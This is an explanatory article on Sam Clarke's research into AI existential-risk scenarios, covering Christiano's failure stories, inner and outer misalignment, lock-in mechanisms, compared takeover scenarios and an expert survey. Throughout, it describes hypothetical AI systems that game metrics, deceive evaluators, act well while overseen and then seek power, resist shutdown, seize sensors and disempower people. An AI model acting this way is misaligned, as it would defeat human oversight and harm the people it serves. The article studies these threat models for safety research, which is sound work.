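# Sam Clarke on AI existential risk scenarios and paths to AI takeover

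## Who is Sam Clarke, and what debate was the work meant to clarify?

Sam Clarke is a researcher based in Britain who, between 2020 and 2023, tried to clarify the many accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People in the field call these accounts risk scenarios or threat models. Clarke mostly studied scenarios that others had proposed, asking what each one assumes, how they differ and whether specialists believe them. His work includes a comparison, written with Sammy Martin, of seven ways AI systems could take control, and a survey of safety and governance researchers.

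Clarke's background is in computer science and philosophy. In the summer of 2020 he held a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes a six-week remote programme with 27 fellows. Clarke spent about 70 hours, mostly during the fellowship, on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), an essay on whether a gradual loss of control to AI would become permanent. He then moved from New Zealand to Cambridge for a one-year post as research assistant to Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* grant report (2020) lists $4,455 towards the move.

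In Cambridge, Clarke researched the main sources of risk from advanced AI. He then became Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where his job was to answer high-level questions about the organisation's programmes and direction, according to a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). GovAI's *Team* page for 2026 does not list him. His latest listed posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, two pieces on talent and aptitudes for AI governance, date from June 2023.

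### The classic story and its critics

The debate Clarke joined goes back to the 2000s. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, speculative futurism then gave way to arguments from decision theory, which treat an AI system as a rational agent that acts to maximise expected value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were prominent in that work. Their picture of catastrophe, which many readers know from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, centres on a single AI system that quickly goes from modest abilities to far more than human ones. While it is weak, it cooperates because its makers could still switch it off. Once it has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome everyone else, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals, a moment Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

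Much of this depends on how quickly AI capabilities improve. Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, separated the book's focus on the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want) from its assumption that capabilities will jump. If one system leaps ahead, no rival is close enough to check it, and its designers have no earlier series of weaker, visibly flawed systems to learn from. The treacherous turn also relies on the jump. If progress is gradual, each of these claims needs a new defence.

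Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, raised the same issue in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He questioned the "brain in a box" picture, in which a world with little advanced AI suddenly gains a single generally intelligent system, and considered what would change if progress were smooth. In an application quoted by the Long-Term Future Fund, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, wrote that he and other critics had faulted the early arguments for applying formalisms such as utility maximisation where they do not fit. He wanted to reason instead from cognitive science and the evolution of human intelligence.

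None of these critics concluded that AI was safe. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Katja Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump but still saw misaligned AI as the danger. Other writers turned to misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition. Clarke and his co-authors said they conducted their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) because most alternatives to the older argument existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review, and it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

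### Christiano's two stories

The new blog post that most influenced Clarke's work was *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It tells two stories, which Clarke calls WFLL 1 and WFLL 2. Both take place in a world where people have deployed AI widely over several years.

WFLL 1 starts from the fact that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder to do that way, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning relies on fast feedback, so it will improve persuasion sooner than advice, and the same gap opens wherever people care about something they cannot easily measure.

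Suppose a police force hands its decisions to an AI system. Its developers cannot turn "prevent crime" into a number, so they reward the system for fewer *reported* crimes. At first, better patrols reduce both actual and reported crime. Once the simple improvements run out, the easiest way to lower the figure is to interfere with reporting. The system can suppress complaints, hide its own failures and give residents a false sense of security. In Christiano's version, it eventually coerces and manipulates citizens. People notice some of this and improve the measure, which helps for a while. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to work out how to fix it, so they leave the repairs to other AI systems, which have measurable targets of their own.

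Human police forces have already shown a milder form of the problem. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American departments use to track crime and police activity, and that feeds into officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers put the real fall at about 40%. (He took the figures from a podcast, so they are rough.)

The same thing could happen in companies, legislatures and investment funds at once. Most indicators would look excellent, and people really would get richer for a time. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. There might never be a day when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, yet human reasoning would have less and less effect on where society was heading. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Nobody has to die in this scenario, so it counts as an existential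 catastrophe only if the loss of control is permanent. Clarke's 2020 essay set out to fill a gap in the argument, which was whether the loss would be permanent.

WFLL 2 begins in training, which tests a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. If some of these behaviours, in systems that understand the world well, amount to seeking influence, they will score well too, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Selecting harder for systems that seem trustworthy does not obviously help, since it also rewards skill at seeming trustworthy.

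Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful for a long time. Occasionally one causes an incident, as when an automated company absconds with its money, or a police system about to be decommissioned for bad behaviour seizes resources to defend itself. If people deal with small failures efficiently, they may never get a medium-sized warning shot, an accident bad enough to force a serious response. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack occurs at a time when society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A few systems stop behaving as intended, the disturbance pushes others to do the same, and people face influence-seeking systems they cannot remove. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he also allows for a quiet version in which generals give an order and find that it is not carried out.

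Christiano says he does not know how likely training is to produce influence-seekers, but he finds it "very plausible" that the behaviour appears by default. A wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, and may get them roughly right before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

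Many readers, including Clarke and Ngo, took WFLL 1 to be about narrow tools without goals of their own. Clarke later corrected this, writing that the systems in both stories are equally general and agentic, and that the stories differ in how the systems' objectives carry over from training to the world. He added that, as far as he could tell, neither story describes a different kind of concern from the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised, since in each case AI systems gain control of humanity's future. On that reading, the "shift" in arguments was smaller than it looked, and Christiano's contribution was to show how the same concern could apply without the sudden jump.

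### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers commonly divide the ways a system can end up with the wrong goal into two kinds. In *outer misalignment*, the training objective does not reward the behaviour people want. The police system is an example because it does exactly what earns reward, and the fault lies in rewarding fewer reports. In *inner misalignment*, the system ends up with a goal other than the training objective. For example, a game-playing agent that earns reward for reaching a coin may learn to run right if the coin always sits at the far right of the level. If developers then move the coin, the agent will run past it to the end of the level, still playing as competently as before, unlike a system that has simply broken down.

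In his longer correction, Clarke treats both WFLL 1 and WFLL 2 as cases of learned objectives generalising in the wrong way, although his short summary comes close to classifying the first as outer misalignment and the second as inner. If developers give up on crime statistics and train the police system on human judgements of its work, for example, it may learn to do whatever people rate highly, which is still not the same as preventing crime. One can blame either the ratings or what the system learned from them, so the failure doesn't fit clearly into either category.

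### The case for expecting either failure

Examples like these show that misalignment is possible. Clarke wanted to know whether it was plausible in advanced systems, so he asked other researchers in a post titled *Collection of arguments to expect (outer and inner) alignment failure?* He requested concise versions of the strongest arguments and posted a first list himself.

For outer misalignment, the list draws on Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles*. The behaviour people want from a very capable AI involves ideas such as consent, helpfulness and obedience, which nobody can define precisely in realistic settings. Developers can use proxies, but then Goodhart's law applies: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Some undesirable behaviour will score very well on the proxy, and training will reinforce it. Comparatively primitive systems already fail this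 way on objectives far simpler than "be helpful".

The case for inner misalignment is longer and less certain. One argument is that some subgoals, especially acquiring influence, help with almost any final goal. Pursuing them may bring reward so reliably during training that a system comes to value them for their own sake. Another argument is that a system may learn rules of thumb instead of the full objective, either because it lacks the capacity to represent the objective or because training finds the rules of thumb first. Like the agent's habit of running right, these rules work on the training data but fail in new conditions.

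Clarke thought the simple version of each of two other popular arguments was "quite weak". One is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans mostly pursue other things. Clarke doubted that anyone had examined closely enough how far machine learning resembles evolution. The other is that the training objective is one small target among all the objectives that would do equally well in training. He replied that people hit small, improbable targets all the time.

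Clarke kept looking for firmer arguments about inner misalignment. In a comment on another post, he passed on a correction from Evan Hubinger about the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that gave the topic much of its vocabulary. A model that performs well on varied tasks needs a detailed picture of the world, and that picture probably already includes the training objective. Storing the objective again in the part of the model that holds its goals would waste capacity. Clarke also tried to restate Yudkowsky's view that an AI capable enough to stop every other AI from destroying the world must be very good at steering events towards a chosen outcome, and that it would be unnatural for such a system to let people change that outcome. Even so, he said he had seen no good argument that inner misalignment was plausibly the *main* problem, though he thought it might be a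 big one.

Part of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that the core problem is a missing safety argument, because nobody knows how to rule out that training has produced a system with its own misaligned goals. That is reason enough to worry for someone who must certify a system as safe. But Clarke was considering how to divide effort between technical alignment, policy and other causes, so he needed some idea of how likely the failure is.

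Two people besides Clarke answered the post. Steven Byrnes pointed to a threat model he had written up, with five "inner" arguments and two "outer" ones, and warned that he used these words slightly differently from most people. Koen Holtman was more sceptical. He complained that few people working on inner alignment define it, either mathematically or with clear toy examples, and called it a "suitcase word" that everyone fills with their own meaning. Clarke agreed that the terminology was a mess but defended the concept, because people seemed to agree on particular examples in existing systems. He invited Holtman to find a toy example where his definition failed. Holtman read the research behind the examples and liked its approach, which measures separately whether a system's objective and its capabilities are robust to new conditions and doesn't rely on a single meaning of "inner alignment".

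The researcher Alex Turner later raised a deeper objection to the vocabulary in an essay that the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). Turner criticises the strategy of writing down what people want almost perfectly, training on it, and then getting the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that every step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, showing that inner and outer alignment are each hard does not show that alignment itself is hard, because a good outcome may not require solving either one in that form.

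Holtman also thought that enough collections already existed, including whole books such as *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. Clarke answered that he meant less than a page per argument, with a frank assessment of its strength. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* later came close to that format, with short summaries and selected counterarguments. One counterargument is that the argument from competent AI systems with bad goals seems to apply to corporations too, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

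The most substantial disagreement in the thread was about society. Holtman believed that engineers already had plenty of ways to build an emergency stop button for AI. He found it more convincing that people would refuse to press it, as they had failed to rein in the oil and tobacco industries, though he said an optimist could argue that climate change was teaching everyone a lesson. Clarke sided with the pessimists. He saw little evidence that humanity had learned from oil, and even less that it knew how to solve collective action problems. But he admitted that no argument combining the technology with society's response to it, including the one he had attempted, was yet clear enough to distil.

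## How could AI systems take control, and how do the stories differ?

In the 2020 essay, Clarke proposed five mechanisms that might keep people in WFLL 1 from ever taking back the decisions they had handed to AI. Together, these could lead to *lock-in*, where a bad state of the world becomes permanent or nearly so. He assumed AI would already be running a very large share of the economy.

### Five ways to get stuck

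The first mechanism is a *collective action problem*. A company or government that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it, so each has a reason to carry on even if they would all be better off stopping. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that the department's crime-prediction software is biased against people of colour. Hiring staff to work on the problem would cost money, reported crime might rise, and the chief's career would suffer.

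*Regulatory capture* makes this worse, because the people who profit from AI have the money to fight new rules. Clarke writes that Facebook knew viral misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 US presidential election, yet spent $17 million lobbying the government in 2019, when regulators were trying to act.

It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong, because for a while people really are better off than before. Anyone who thinks the world is fine can point to rising numbers, since the systems are optimising those numbers, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

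These factors explain only delay. Clarke's case for permanence depends more on *dependency and deskilling*. Suppose researchers discovered that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. Clarke expects people would look for ways to modify the grid and some would try to discredit the research, but nobody would switch the power off, because doing so would destabilise society and make war more likely. AI could become just as hard to give up. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, society would probably close most medical and law schools to save money, leaving few people able to do that work.

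The last mechanism is *opposition* from the AI systems. They may keep the indicators looking so good that nobody notices a problem, or resist being switched off because that would lower their scores. How far they could go depends on how general they are. A narrow police system that minimises complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could undermine the leaders of the opposition, or cut funding for research into AI with better goals. Vanessa Kosoy, who commented on the essay, expected general systems to prevail because long-term planning brings large economic, political and military gains to whoever deploys it.

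### New Zealand and other precedents

Clarke then looked for cases in which these mechanisms had already operated. He thought the closest was the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future.

Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns and metal tools, especially as the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns, but these trades hurt the Māori collectively. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, making room for more settlers. The danger was hard to see early on, because most contact was peaceful and trade made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated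 more of it under an 1863 law, and fought the New Zealand Wars.

Clarke's other two precedents fit less closely. Short-term incentives, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change, but the damage is irreversible for physical reasons. Farming arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years, yet farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations the farmers could not have gone back to foraging.

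Clarke called this evidence "far from decisive". People got stuck in all three cases, and he left it to future work to look for cases where the same mechanisms didn't cause lock-in. Without such cases, the precedents can't show how often lock-in happens. Still, he expected AI to strengthen some of the mechanisms. For example, misinformation could divide people's attention enough to prevent them from acting together, even if it convinced no one of anything false. He was less sure whether faster change would be better or worse. Faster climate change might have alarmed people sooner, but if AI moves too fast, the first warning may be the catastrophe itself. On balance, he thought faster was perhaps worse, since institutions are slow even once they are alarmed.

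### How bad would the locked-in world be?

Clarke left this open, and described four possibilities:

- AI systems become vastly more powerful than humans, who slowly die out.
- People no longer suffer from disease or ageing, but they have no real freedom or understanding of the world, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
- Life is better than today, but human values are only one influence among many, and humanity gets to use 1% of the resources it could have reached in space.
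- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the systems' targets along the way, though humanity still falls short of its full potential.

He thought Christiano had the third in mind, but couldn't see why it was the most likely. In that outcome, people would be better off than anyone now alive, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only in comparison with what humanity could have achieved. Existing institutions don't settle which outcome is most likely. Clarke thought CompStat, the police system, may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, whereas the pressure on academics to "publish or perish" is somewhat harmful but plausibly does more good than harm.

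Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought the end result would be extinction. In his example, a police AI could go from education programmes to reducing lead pollution to rewiring everyone's brain to obey the law, with no sharp line between them. Human survival is a very specific outcome, so Hobson expected it only if an AI was aiming for it. He allowed that people might first survive for decades while things went wrong in the way Clarke described. His argument depends on systems optimising their targets without limit, a stronger assumption than WFLL 1 needs.

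Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, mostly agreed with it. He expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition, and gave the other three mechanisms less weight. But he disputed Clarke's claim that tampering would be harder to catch in AI systems than in human institutions. Shah argued that the inside of a machine learning system is easier to examine than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI shouldn't make much difference, though replacing a whole institution with one system might.

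Clarke admitted that he had been picturing AI replacing whole institutions, and that WFLL 1 was closer to replacing individuals. He still doubted that an organisation of AI workers would keep its human structure. People start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. If a less familiar structure worked better, competition would favour it, even if outsiders found it harder to understand. Shah accepted this, apart from the point about copying.

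### Seven takeover stories

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares WFLL 1 with six other stories. It defines *AI takeover* as a situation in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer (a bad training objective) or inner (a goal other than the training objective).

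| Scenario | Speed | One or many | Misalignment | When control becomes irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | After one system rapidly becomes superintelligent |
| Flash economy | Jump over several months | Many | Outer | By the second year, when people depend on AI-run industries they can't overpower |
| WFLL 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | At no distinct moment |
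| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | When systems can seize their own sensors and stop anyone interfering |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer, and more severe | When people can no longer stop systems using up what humans need to live |
| WFLL 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | During a war, disaster or other crisis |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Fast, but no sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | When one AI gets far enough ahead to defeat all opposition |

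Christiano also wrote "Another (outer) alignment failure story". Flash economy and Production Web come from the researcher Andrew Critch, and the soft-takeoff story comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. Clarke and Martin warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and might have gotten some of them wrong.

Their most useful idea is that outer misalignment comes in degrees. They compare a training objective to a "sensory window" through which an AI system views the world. The window might include many measures, such as human feedback, GDP, unemployment and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make the view look good. If the window is wide, it is hard to do that while the world gets much worse.

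In WFLL 1, life continues to look pretty good to people even as they lose control. Clarke and Martin guess there is a 50:50 chance that the systems leave some humans alone, because it would be hard to kill everyone without it showing up in the metrics.

The window is narrower in "Another (outer) alignment failure story". Early on, a factory might collude with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Developers respond by adding sensors and penalising collusion, which works for a while and gives them false confidence. Eventually the AI systems become so capable that controlling the sensors is easier than improving the world, and they kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

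In Production Web, the systems pursue only something like total output and give no weight to human approval. They don't need to become capable of fooling people or faking sensor readings. They can start using up drinking water and atmospheric oxygen as soon as humans cannot stop them. The point of no return therefore comes even earlier, and extinction is the only likely outcome.

A narrow window should also mean more warning shots, since fewer accidents affect the systems' scores. That makes these stories harder to believe in one respect, because they need an explanation for why people see the accidents and carry on anyway.

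### Why wouldn't people stop?

People have years to respond in the slow stories, but no time in a sudden takeover. In *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, Martin and Clarke (2021) presented their comparison together with a sequel on this problem, *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*, which Martin wrote with Clarke's help.

AI systems could take control partly because competitive pressure creates incentives to deploy them despite the danger. Martin offers two historical comparisons with different outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage. But the world kept increasing its use of fossil fuels after plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Which comparison fits AI better depends on how soon the harm appears and who suffers it. Nuclear retaliation would be quick and would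 hit the country that started the war, whereas the harm from climate change comes late and falls on everyone.

The rest of the answer depends on how "hackable" alignment is, or how far developers can get by fixing problems as they appear. If small fixes always work, AI ends up safe. If they never work, there will probably be many early accidents, and with luck people will slow down. Martin thinks the most dangerous case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, people gain confidence and hand over more decisions, and the fixes then fail on systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He argues that outer alignment is heading this way, because the best available method is to train systems to make the world look good to human judges. He is less sure about inner alignment.

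The two posts differ on how much competitive pressure "Another (outer) alignment failure story" assumes. In the first, Clarke and Martin say it probably requires stronger pressure than WFLL 1, or faster progress, because people have to ignore more warning shots. In the sequel, Martin says it assumes weaker pressure, because people put so much effort into repairs. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that these comparisons are more useful for identifying a story's assumptions than for ranking the stories by likelihood.

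Martin also varied the assumptions to produce new scenarios. In "Automated War", countries put AI systems in charge of drones and weapons factories. The systems pursue their operators' goals well at first, but they are bad at modelling one another and at predicting who would win a fight. They commit themselves in advance to destructive wars, and their operators can't make them stand down.

One commenter objected that by listing only bad outcomes, Clarke and Martin had hidden the gradual boundary between takeover and peaceful coexistence. The commenter argued that AI systems in an economy might learn that the best way to gain resources is to provide what others will pay for. People had also feared that Standard Oil, IBM and AT&T would end up owning everything, the commenter added, but competition usually prevented it. The reply was that this could well work if alignment is hackable enough.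 Clarke and Martin agreed that the boundary is blurred in places, but expected most futures to fall clearly on one side, with humanity either keeping control or losing more and more of it.

### The 2022 review

Clarke and Martin described Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as an elaboration of WFLL 2. Shah pointed out that it applied more widely, and Carlsmith agreed. He meant it to cover basically all the scenarios, fast or slow, with one system or many, so long as misaligned AI seeks power and this leads to catastrophe.

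Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind assessed the report more fully in *Threat Model Literature Review*, when they set out to decide which alignment research to prioritise. They liked how Carlsmith split the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, arriving at about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. But they thought that multiplying so many uncertain claims might bias the overall estimate downwards, and complained that he hadn't explained how developers would come to build such systems.

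Kenton and colleagues were more critical of WFLL 2. They found it plausible that power-seeking would arise by default, but they couldn't judge how likely the cascade of failures was because the story didn't specify which systems would fail or how. They wondered why governments wouldn't keep humans in charge of military decisions. They also noted that there was little evidence at the time of power-seeking in machine learning systems, and that training might never produce a deceptive strategy even if one would score well.

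By then other researchers had begun to describe the training process. The review includes a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which a company trains a model called Alex using human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Alex learns how its training works and what its evaluators want to see, behaves well while humans are in control, and seeks power once that control weakens. This work complements Clarke and Martin's, which had mostly compared what happens after deployment. Classification remained contentious. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* described DeepMind's categories for the technical causes of misalignment as inadequate and gave a more detailed version.

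### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the later work closest to Clarke's 2020 essay, but it has a different starting point. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if each AI system did what its operators asked. Clarke mentioned a similar worry in a footnote and left it for another time.

Their central claim is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has more reason to educate them and take some notice of what they want than one funded by oil revenue. If AI supplied the labour, the tax revenue and the police, every government would be in a position more like the oil-funded one's.

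Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 post but not Clarke's essay, though much of their argument matches the mechanisms Clarke describes. They also largely agree with him about collective action. They argue that companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least power.

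Regulatory capture is part of a wider problem, in which influence over the economy, culture or the state can be used to gain influence over the other two. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes. A remedy such as having the state share out the profits from AI can backfire, because people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

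Clarke's ambiguity reappears in "relative disempowerment", where people stay wealthy and the economy seems to thrive, but they lose their say in how it runs. People may also stop training for a job as soon as they expect AI to take it, which makes AI more likely to take it. Deskilling would then start sooner than Clarke imagined, since he pictured schools closing once AI held most professional jobs.

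The stories differ most over whether AI systems must oppose people. Clarke's fifth mechanism requires AI systems that act to protect their own objectives, while the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues requires only that people and institutions follow ordinary incentives. In that scenario, by the time people want to reverse course, they have lost their leverage, because strikes matter less when machines can do the work and an automated security force could stop protests before they had any effect. If this is right, making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to keep people in control.

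The argument is also easiest to question here, since people with obedient AI could ask it to help them regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In their worst case, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which would bring the story close to the first of Clarke's four outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this version to map gradual loss of control, from lost jobs to people being unable to meet their basic needs.

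Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that a society sliding towards catastrophe would produce organised resistance and serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrived. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and redistribution, and explain why each might fail. But Jedlička is right that they say much less about what could make resistance succeed. The same is true of Clarke's essay, where all five mechanisms push towards lock-in and the search for cases in which people escaped it is left to future work.

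## Which scenarios do researchers find likely, and what follows from their disagreement?

In August 2020, about a year before Clarke and Martin published their comparison, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked specialists how likely each takeover scenario was. They invited 135 people working on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) replied. In June 2021 the three researchers published a short version of the results as the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and kept the full version private.

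### What the survey asked

The organisers told respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and asked how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

- **"Superintelligence"**: a rapid takeover by a single hostile AI system. (The organisers later regretted the name, because Bostrom's book describes many other scenarios.)
- **WFLL 2**: Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI systems.
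- **WFLL 1**: Christiano's story about easily measured goals, counted only if neither of the scenarios above also happens.
- **War**: people fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- **Misuse**: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

A sixth option covered all "other scenarios".

The question assumes that an AI catastrophe happens, so a respondent's answer for war has to be multiplied by their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to get the absolute chance of catastrophe through war. The published summary doesn't give the overall estimates, but the blogger Scott Alexander reported from the full results, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, that the median was about 10%. Someone who held that view and gave war 12.5% would put the absolute chance of catastrophe through war at 0.10 × 0.125,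 or 1.25%. Estimates of the overall chance ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so two respondents could both have given war 12.5% while one thought it a thousand times more likely to happen than the other did.

### Similar averages, different opinions

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", because a few respondents gave very high estimates. Each scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

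The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50%. This is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is possible because medians don't add up the way means do. A respondent who strongly favours one scenario and dismisses the other two gives a high total but lowers the medians for the two they dismiss.

The five scenarios received similar probabilities on average, but few researchers found all five about equally likely. About 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

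The organisers also measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the group's mean. To give readers a sense of scale, they imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the respondents would answer 100% and the rest 0%, so the mean would be about 16.7%. One sixth of the group would be 83.3 percentage points from the mean and five sixths would be 16.7 points from it:

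(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 percentage points

The actual deviations were between 9 and 18 points, roughly one third to two thirds of what total polarisation would produce. The respondents disagreed a lot, but they did not hold their views firmly. The median respondent rated their certainty at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

The researchers also didn't divide into clear schools of thought. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, the organisers found only weak correlations. They said the correlations might have been stronger if they hadn't told respondents to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. Alexander noticed a slight tendency for people to worry about their own field, with policy specialists giving more weight to war and misuse. He had expected everyone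 to rank both higher, because people could do terrible things with AI before anyone built a system capable of taking over.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. The organisers warned against treating this as a rejection of Bostrom's argument, because some respondents may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

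### Does disagreement show where research is needed?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that studying the scenarios' likelihood in more detail would be very valuable. As a group, respondents gave all five about the same probability, yet "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others, most of which had only become prominent in the previous four years or so. The result for "other scenarios" also supported further study. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of these scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up.

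This follows only if more study can reduce the disagreement. The organisers acknowledged that progress might be difficult if people still disagreed after several attempts to clarify the issues, but they argued that few people had tried, so plenty of easy work remained. This was a reasonable guess in 2021, but nothing in the survey data supports it. The results would also need to change what somebody does. If the same precautions would help against several scenarios, it matters less which is most likely.

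Some of the disagreement may also have come from the questions. Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped, so there was no single correct way to divide the probability among them. The survey also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. If nobody had built highly advanced AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that such an AI would have prevented then destroyed civilisation, that would count as a catastrophe due to AI. The organisers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and they couldn't tell how respondents had read the question. One critic objected that the definition lumps together the dangers of too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses. The organisers replied that they had only wanted to know what people thought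 would go wrong, not what to do about it.

Another reader used the results to compare fields of work, matching each scenario with a field that would make it less likely. The reader calculated that improving cooperation would be only about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work don't correspond to scenarios one to one. For example, some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely. He thought it more useful to compare specific plans than whole fields.

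The reader answered that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several fields, and that the figures shouldn't be discarded unless better ones exist. That is fair, but it doesn't address Clarke's point about cooperation. The probability of a single scenario doesn't show the value of work that reduces several risks at once. The probabilities also leave out how much difference an extra researcher could make. This omission affects the organisers' conclusion too, though they were recommending research into the scenarios, not ranking ways to prevent them.

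In October 2021 Clarke published what he had learned from running the survey. The team had tested the questions in about ten calls, each with someone who thought aloud while filling in the survey. Testers were good at finding flaws but bad at fixing them. One would suggest changing something, such as whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, and the next would suggest changing it back.

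Clarke's main regret was asking for precise probabilities of loosely defined scenarios. Two people could have different events in mind when they estimated the chance of WFLL 1, and the organisers would average their answers without noticing. He thought they should have included more open questions, or considered interviews or the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after reading one another's reasons. They also hadn't registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which Clarke gave as a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of the conclusions. A commenter with survey experience agreed with much of this but warned that open questions take longer, tire people out, and can make answers even harder to compare.

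*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews. Interviewees most often described takeover by unaligned AI as the way an existential disaster could happen, although some explicitly rejected the assumptions behind that scenario. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality, or the gradual disempowerment of humans. An interviewer can ask which assumption someone rejects, while the 2020 survey could only record a low estimate.

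### How independent are the experts?

Agreement among 75 researchers is much weaker evidence if most of them got their views from the same few people. Clarke raised this problem for AI timelines, or estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive, in an October 2022 post titled *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He suspected that few of the people who quote a date had worked one out themselves, and that everything the community knew might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Someone who hears the same date from twenty acquaintances may become too confident in it if they don't realise that all twenty took it from one report. Clarke asked people to say whose view they were relying on, and thought the same habit could help discussions of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

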